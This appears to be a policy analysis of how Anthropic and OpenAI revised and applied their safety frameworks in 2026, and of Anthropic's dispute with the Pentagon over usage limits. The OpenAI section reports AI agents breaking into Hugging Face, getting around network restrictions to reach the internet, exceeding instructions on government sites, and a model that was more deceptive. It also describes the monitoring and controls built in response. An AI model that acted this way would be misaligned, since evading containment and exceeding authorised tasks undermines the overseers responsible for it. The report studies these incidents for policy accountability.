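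Anthropic did something similar in 2026 with its threshold for AI research. The old policy set this at a model that could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming hard to establish and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one. The old rule would not have been very difficult to follow, since it mainly required ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks of misaligned models were acceptable. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same material. It probably wasn't trying to avoid those requirements, but it had again changed a threshold when its model was very close to it.

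### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, restructured the whole policy. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares the previous version with the new policy, including amendments up to July 2026, as set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Subject | May 2025 | 2026 |
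|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | Not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | To carry out its own plans, publish its view of the risks and encourage the industry to do more |
| Safeguards not ready | Use equally good temporary measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of equally capable models until security is adequate | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
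| Careless rivals | A footnote allows Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Rivals' conduct is a central reason for the policy's design |
| Help for novices with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Theft of weights by governments | Protection required at the most advanced AI-research threshold | Recommended to the industry, with no unconditional promise by Anthropic |
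| Automated AI research | First threshold at replacing an entry-level researcher | Threshold at replacing all its researchers and research engineers, or at AI doubling the pace of progress |
| Publication | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when it releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models too, and a public list of safety goals |
| Outside checks | Yearly review of whether it followed procedure | The same, plus outside review of some Risk Reports |

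Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, but it weakened its commitments on more dangerous models. The improvements are mostly in disclosure. Williams and Freund think the Risk Reports are valuable because they explain why the company decided to go ahead, and because a model can be dangerous inside a company before its release. But they object that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out. Outside review is compulsory only if a model passes the automated-research threshold and the company has also cut important information from the public report. Since April 2026, however, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's board, can request a review at any time.

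The new safety goals are explicitly not firm commitments. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of them, launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it, but Anthropic did replace the research goal with more detailed ones.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Part of the promise to pause remains. Anthropic says it will delay development or release in two situations, both involving a model that passes the automated-research threshold. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument.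 It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the case that worries people most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. In April 2026 it added wording to clarify that it remains free to do so, though any company can pause without a policy that permits it.

The second promise resembles the pledges discussed at the start of this report, which can work when each developer would wait if the other did. But it requires much better information than those examples assumed. Anthropic needs strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors, so a single secretive one would release Anthropic from the promise.

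### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main argument is that one company can't keep the world safe by pausing AI development on its own. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Anthropic also found that the thresholds didn't work as warnings. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial finishes, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was unclear and the political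 climate was hostile to regulation.

Anthropic may also have been unable to meet some of the later requirements alone. It cites a report in which RAND, an American research institute, says that security against the most capable government hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to satisfy, but said this would defeat the purpose.

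Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous. If declaring that a model has crossed a line means a ruinous pause, everyone involved will be tempted to find that it hasn't. This is a real problem with strict promises that a company polices itself, and a reason to let somebody else run the tests, which would address the temptation without removing the promise.

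### Can a company bind itself?

The obvious criticism is that the policy doesn't bind Anthropic, because the company can revise it at will. The commitment to pause mattered only if stopping would badly hurt the company, which is also when it has most reason to rewrite the policy. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can't veto them. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

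When Anthropic revises the policy, though, it has to publish the new text and a list of changes, and it loses trust if the changes look self-serving. Suppose a company considers that loss of trust as bad as losing $10 million. It will install a safeguard that costs $4 million rather than rewrite the rule, but it will rewrite the rule rather than accept a pause that costs $100 million. This would explain Anthropic's record fairly well. The company met the ASL-3 standard for Opus 4, with some adjustment to the wording, and dropped its commitment to pause before it ever had to pause. On this view, a revisable policy can change moderately expensive decisions but will fail on the most expensive ones. Each revision may also weaken the policy, because outsiders who expect revisions have less trust to withdraw.

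Williams and Freund defend the rewrite by comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would be harmful. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The promise was also already conditional because of the exception, which Anthropic had broadened considerably in October 2024.

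This is a good defence of the decision in 2026, but it does little to justify the previous two and a half years. Many people took the pause to be binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. Employees, customers and officials may have trusted the company more because of a promise it was unlikely to keep. Dropping the promise also had a drawback, even if nobody at Anthropic expected to pause. Breaking an explicit promise would have attracted a lot of attention, and a pause would have been a convincing sign that the danger was serious. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is high and then justifies the release is unlikely to have the same effect.

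Anthropic also had options between an unrealistic pause and a list of goals. Williams and Freund suggest minimum levels of safety staffing or spending, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could have kept such promises whatever its rivals did. Williams and Freund add that if the real problem is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

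### The AI Safety Index and the wider retreat

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's condition concerns rivals' releases.

For the Summer 2026 edition of its Index, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. It arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to governance. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew about, judging it against a fixed standard. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, and then averaged the areas.

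| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Changes the Index recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Restore the promise to pause; use numerical thresholds tied to risk |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Stop leaders from overruling the internal safety advisory group; make thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Reverse its retreat on pausing; say who can halt a release independently of top executives |
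| Meta | D+ | C- | Make thresholds measurable; set up audits of the framework |

Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each received a D- overall, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic had the best framework grade even though it had just dropped its central promise, and its overall grade was unchanged from the previous edition in December 2025. The framework grade may be justified, because the experts were grading how well a framework identifies, measures and manages risks, and Anthropic's remained comparatively detailed. But a good grade doesn't show that a framework would stop a profitable release. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves, and that it may confuse poor disclosure with poor practice.

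The institute also campaigns on the issue it grades. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and one of the Index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. An organisation with these aims will naturally see the loss of a pause promise as very serious. The separate expert panel only partly solves this problem, because the institute chose the experts and the indicators.

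The campaigning hardly matters for Anthropic, since anyone can compare the company's old and new texts, but it matters more for how to describe the change. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Anthropic's policy doesn't go that far. It allows the company to proceed when the risk from the whole industry is high, but if the decision rests largely on the argument that rivals pose the same danger, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

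By mid-2026 some developers were again discussing a pause. The Index reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three wanted several leading companies in both the United States and China to stop at the same time, on terms everyone could verify, and none promised to pause first.

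## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training without waiting for its rivals, although it wanted any general slowdown to include them. OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to halt development of a sufficiently dangerous model. But the stoppages also followed a serious security incident, so it is hard to say how much that promise contributed to them.

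### What the April 2025 version required

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was in force when the events of 2026 began. It deals with "severe harm," meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement |
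| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

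OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model with High abilities, and must protect the model from theft while developing it. A model with Critical abilities also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what those safeguards would be, so for each of the three abilities it promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

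The commitment to halt is weaker than it sounds, because the halt ends once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, and OpenAI writes the specification. The general rule that safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk during development is more demanding, though OpenAI also decides what is sufficient. The company said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, so a reader in 2025 could reasonably have assumed that a published Critical standard would exist by the time it was needed.

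### Who decides, and the clause on rivals

For each important model, OpenAI's staff prepare a report on whether it has crossed a threshold and, if necessary, another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews both and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, then makes the final decision.

The chief executive or that delegate also appoints the group's members and its chair, and can reject its advice or decide without it. The framework states that the group can't "filibuster." Changes to the framework go through the same process. The main check is the board, which can reverse decisions and whose Safety and Security Committee can demand information. Unless the board intervenes, one executive can conclude that a model is below a threshold, that its safeguards are good enough, or that the rule needs changing.

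The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards, according to the company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

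Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, and OpenAI normally required an 8. If a rival released a similar model with a score of 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more careful than the rival. It would have to judge that this barely changed the overall risk, but that is easier to argue when the rival's model is very badly protected, since attackers can already use it. The requirement to announce the change is probably the most useful part of the clause, because OpenAI would break its word if it lowered its standards quietly.

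### The computing power promised to superalignment

OpenAI had made a numerical commitment before. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to research how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to 20% and OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

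The promise was harder to measure than it looked. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it had to give superalignment research 20 units by mid-2027. It could have supplied five a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year, so a low share after ten months did not strictly prove a breach. But the leadership's refusals and the later end of the team make it hard to believe that OpenAI was on course. OpenAI didn't publish the total or the team's share, so outsiders couldn't calculate the percentage themselves and learned of the problem only because people talked to a journalist.

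### July 2026

On 20 July, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal access to a model trained for very long tasks. The model had failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI used the failures to design new tests. This was the company's first known stoppage of the summer, and it had no obvious connection to a threshold.

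The same week, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during testing. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Fortune's Nolan (2026) asked specialists whether the models responsible had reached the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought it looked "awfully like" they had. Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought they had, on a plain reading of the framework. OpenAI did not answer the question and said it was conducting a review.

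Johnson also pointed out how OpenAI could disagree. The first definition of Critical cyber ability requires exploits "of all severity levels" that work against many systems, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the flaws in this case were serious enough. The second definition, a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, fits the incident better, but people could dispute how new the attack was and how well defended the target was. The experts' reading was reasonable but not certain. OpenAI later implicitly rejected it by describing another model as the first it had placed at the Critical level.

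Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. The framework called for OpenAI to go further and halt development if the models were Critical, but it did not call for a pause of this kind if they were only High.

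### Astra and the August pause

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights and began monitoring all its work as an agent. It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

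*OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) described these steps as following the framework's rules. They did follow the rule that a model likely to reach the Critical level needs extra protection during development. But OpenAI did not halt Astra's development altogether. The framework promised a halt only for a model that *had* reached the threshold, and "cannot rule out" does not establish that Astra had. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter on this point, because it required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise.

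OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra tasks remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

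OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pause but gave no figure. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cited experts who estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in alone had cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI kept working on its products and on smaller training runs during the pause.

OpenAI's new monitoring system begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

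OpenAI estimated that this monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors. If those models used 40 of OpenAI's 100 units of computing, monitoring them would use another 8, not the 20 that some coverage implied. The resemblance to the superalignment figure is a coincidence, and the two promises are quite different. OpenAI has attached the monitoring to particular kinds of work, so a team that skips it is breaking a definite internal rule. The superalignment team had a claim on a general budget that other teams also wanted.

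OpenAI made AI monitoring of agents compulsory only after the Hugging Face breach, but it could have done so earlier. More than a year before the breach, in its April 2025 framework, OpenAI listed such a monitor as one possible safeguard for models with High abilities, though it stated that its examples were not a checklist. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that no such monitoring was running on the model that escaped in July because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

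### The rewrite and the preparedness team

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would change the framework to cover training as well as release. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the document dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical. That is a fair reason to revise it, but OpenAI had expected to finish updating the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and it was starting the update when one of its models might already have reached that level.

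The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded at the end of July its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August.

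The disagreement may be largely about what counts as disbanding a team. Either way, OpenAI probably didn't break the framework, which requires a Safety Advisory Group and a leader for safety but not a separate preparedness team. The reorganisation could still matter, because a specialist inside a cyber team may know more about the model but find it harder to object to that team's plans, as ethics staff at other companies have found.

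### Releasing a model with a Critical rating

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

Releasing a Critical model does not in itself breach the framework, which never banned such releases. OpenAI promised to halt development only until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had been describing stricter controls since 7 August. It had also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and it limited access to the most powerful cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company accepted that these limits would prevent some legitimate security work.

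OpenAI can therefore argue that it kept its word. However, its 2025 framework contained detailed security standards only for High models, so outsiders had no earlier Critical standard to compare Astra's protections with. The order of events also made the promise easier to keep. OpenAI said for more than three weeks that Astra *might* be Critical, while continuing some of the model's development, and gave it the rating only when Astra was almost ready for release. A rule that took effect at "cannot rule out" would have required a full halt in early August, at least until OpenAI had specified the safeguards.

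### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The next stoppage was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided on the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. The pause ended on 1 October.

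OpenAI explained the decision by referring to its "safety case," a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said this safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent had shown that the first assumption was false.

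When safeguards don't work as expected, the April 2025 framework tells OpenAI to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it does not mention a pause. For a Critical model, one could argue that a pause follows anyway, since adequate safeguards are compulsory during development. Still, the safety case was a better guide than the framework here. It stated an assumption that a single event could disprove, so staff did not have to debate whether a threshold with several vague terms had been crossed.

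On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents should be compulsory before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In this instance, OpenAI changed its practice before writing the general rule.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that Jain said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September despite a Critical rating, so the test results seem to have mattered more than the rating.

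The framework might have allowed OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It lets OpenAI use good alignment, close monitoring or restricted access to show that a model won't autonomously cause severe harm. If OpenAI held the model back purely because of its alignment results, it went further than its published policy required. In November, OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical.

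That month OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has got online, and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These rules are much more precise than the promise to "halt further development," and OpenAI's engineers can test whether they work.

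### How much the framework explains

The framework's influence is clearest in how OpenAI treated Astra on 7 August. OpenAI tested the model against a threshold it had already published, decided overnight that the model might meet it, and tightened controls the next day. The timing and the stricter rules for Astra both suggest that the threshold mattered. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored Astra whenever it used tools, but required this for other models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above only during reinforcement learning and evaluations.

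A careful company would probably have put more controls on the model that was most capable of hacking even without the framework. But without it, OpenAI might not have told the public so soon, or described the risk in terms that outsiders could use to question the release. By then, experts had been asking OpenAI about the Critical threshold for two weeks, and they could ask such a specific question only because the company had written the threshold down.

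The framework also had some effect when there was no emergency. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI expanded its testing and strengthened its safeguards. This required less sacrifice than pausing a training run, which fits the pattern at Anthropic, where the written policy seems to have influenced decisions that required moderate sacrifices more than those that required large ones.

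The Hugging Face break-in better explains the wider stoppages. OpenAI first paused work across its research clusters before it said anything about Critical abilities. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," as Forlini reports, but it named the incident as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. A company also has an obvious reason to present its safeguards as part of a plan rather than as a reaction to an embarrassment.

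Anthropic offers a rough comparison because in February it had abandoned its general promise to pause. In August it argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by 2 September it had paused some training too. The two companies had made different written promises, but each stopped some work after its agents had misbehaved, which suggests that the incidents mattered more than the wording. OpenAI's pause may itself have put pressure on Anthropic, which weakens the comparison.

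Public pressure probably added to the effect of the incidents. US lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). There is less evidence that the White House forced OpenAI to slow down. An official told Axios that the company had volunteered the news of Astra's delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), and President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes."

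Legal risk is harder to assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit California's AI safety law and the EU's AI Act. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's lawyers must have known that critics would compare the company's conduct with its published promises, as a watchdog had done with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. California did not sue until November, so the lawsuit can't have caused the earlier pauses, though fear of being sued may have contributed.

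On the public evidence, the framework probably made OpenAI's controls on Astra stricter and its announcement earlier, while the break-in did more to cause the general pause and the new monitoring. The Safety Advisory Group's records from early August could change that judgment, particularly if the group cited the Critical threshold to stop work that managers wanted to continue. OpenAI has not had to choose publicly between completely halting a valuable model and breaking its promise, because it had new controls ready before it gave Astra the rating.

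## Anthropic's usage limits and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to blacklist Anthropic unless it dropped two restrictions on how the armed forces could use its Claude models within three days. Anthropic refused. Unlike OpenAI with Astra, it had to choose openly, and its choice was between its written limits and a very large customer.

### The two limits and where they appeared

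A usage policy works only if customers obey it or the developer can catch them breaking it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon agreed to a looser usage policy than Anthropic's public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare."

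These limits were purely contractual. Once Anthropic handed over a model, it could not change the model, shut it down or see what military users asked it.

Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained the limits on the day of the refusal. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets." He said they were excluded because current AI is not reliable enough. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable. This limit could therefore lapse as models improve.

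Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance on the grounds of democratic values, including some surveillance that is legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so the limit did not protect people in other countries.

### The demand and the refusal

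In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat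 treated Claude as dangerous and the second as essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. His under secretary, Emil Michael, had written the memo justifying it. The morning after the signing, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said the two sides were "very close."

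### The court rulings

Hegseth had used two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Law passed in 2010 | Law passed in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An adversary that might sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person who might manipulate a product and so deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
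| Ruling | Set the designation aside on 27 August | Upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

In the California order, Judge Rita Lin described the government's record as slim. Michael's four-page memo contained the whole rationale, and the government had since backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic kept secret access to models already in use. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had denied it a fair process. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

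The appeals court majority looked at much the same events and concluded that Anthropic's speech had not caused the designation. Its reasoning, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relied mainly on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and in January Amodei had published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, yet the Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term.

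If the majority is right, Anthropic was penalized entirely for keeping the limits. If Lin is right, it was penalized partly for arguing about them in public, and a company that refused quietly might have lost only the contract. Either way, the dispute would not have happened if Anthropic had given up the limits.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

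### Who should control a military tool

The government's best argument is that voters elect the president who commands the armed forces but have no say in who runs Anthropic. If Congress allows a certain kind of surveillance or weapon, it is not obvious that a software supplier should be able to forbid it. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by DW said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. By that account, the Pentagon was disputing a supplier's right to set the rule and did not intend to do what the rule prohibited.

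Officers also have to be able to rely on their software. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but a commander would have good reason to dislike having to call mid-operation. Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

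The appeals court was more worried about future versions of Claude than about the ones already installed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new model through training, and the military can't stay on old versions forever. The majority assumed Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive.

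These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to label Anthropic a security risk, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a hidden change.

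Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that the ruling would also affect the company that replaces Anthropic. If the government can treat an openly stated contract limit as a security threat, that company will have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same designation. That would make it much riskier for any developer to limit military use, whatever its published policy says.

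### What the refusal cost

The most direct loss was a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, which Anthropic had won in July 2025. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company. The agreement would have brought in at most about $100 million a year, less than 1% of the roughly $14 billion in annualized sales that Anthropic reported in February 2026.

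The threatened loss was far greater. Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures stood, they would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," because companies that worked for the government would avoid it too. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had an incentive to give a high estimate because it was asking the court for relief. In March, Lin blocked the broadest measures before most of the damage could occur.

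The threatened loss is still the better measure of how much Anthropic was willing to risk. Hegseth had explicitly threatened the designation two days before Amodei refused. If Anthropic had believed there was even a one-in-five chance of losing $3 billion, its expected loss would have been $600 million, three times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement.

The Pentagon's technology chief said that 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, Constantin (2026) reported on 10 September in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The Pentagon expected to move the rest by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Without military users, Anthropic would have little influence over how the military uses AI, which matters if it would have been more careful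 than its replacements.

The government did not cut Anthropic off completely. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, Amodei held talks with White House officials about working together, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. A developer with a less capable product might not have got those talks.

### What it gained

Anthropic gained some goodwill. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart within days of the refusal, though downloads during a news story don't show how many people kept using Claude or paid for it. The ACLU, the Cato Institute, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google joined briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. The docket lists only one brief supporting the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. In the autumn, the former CIA director Leon Panetta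 and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

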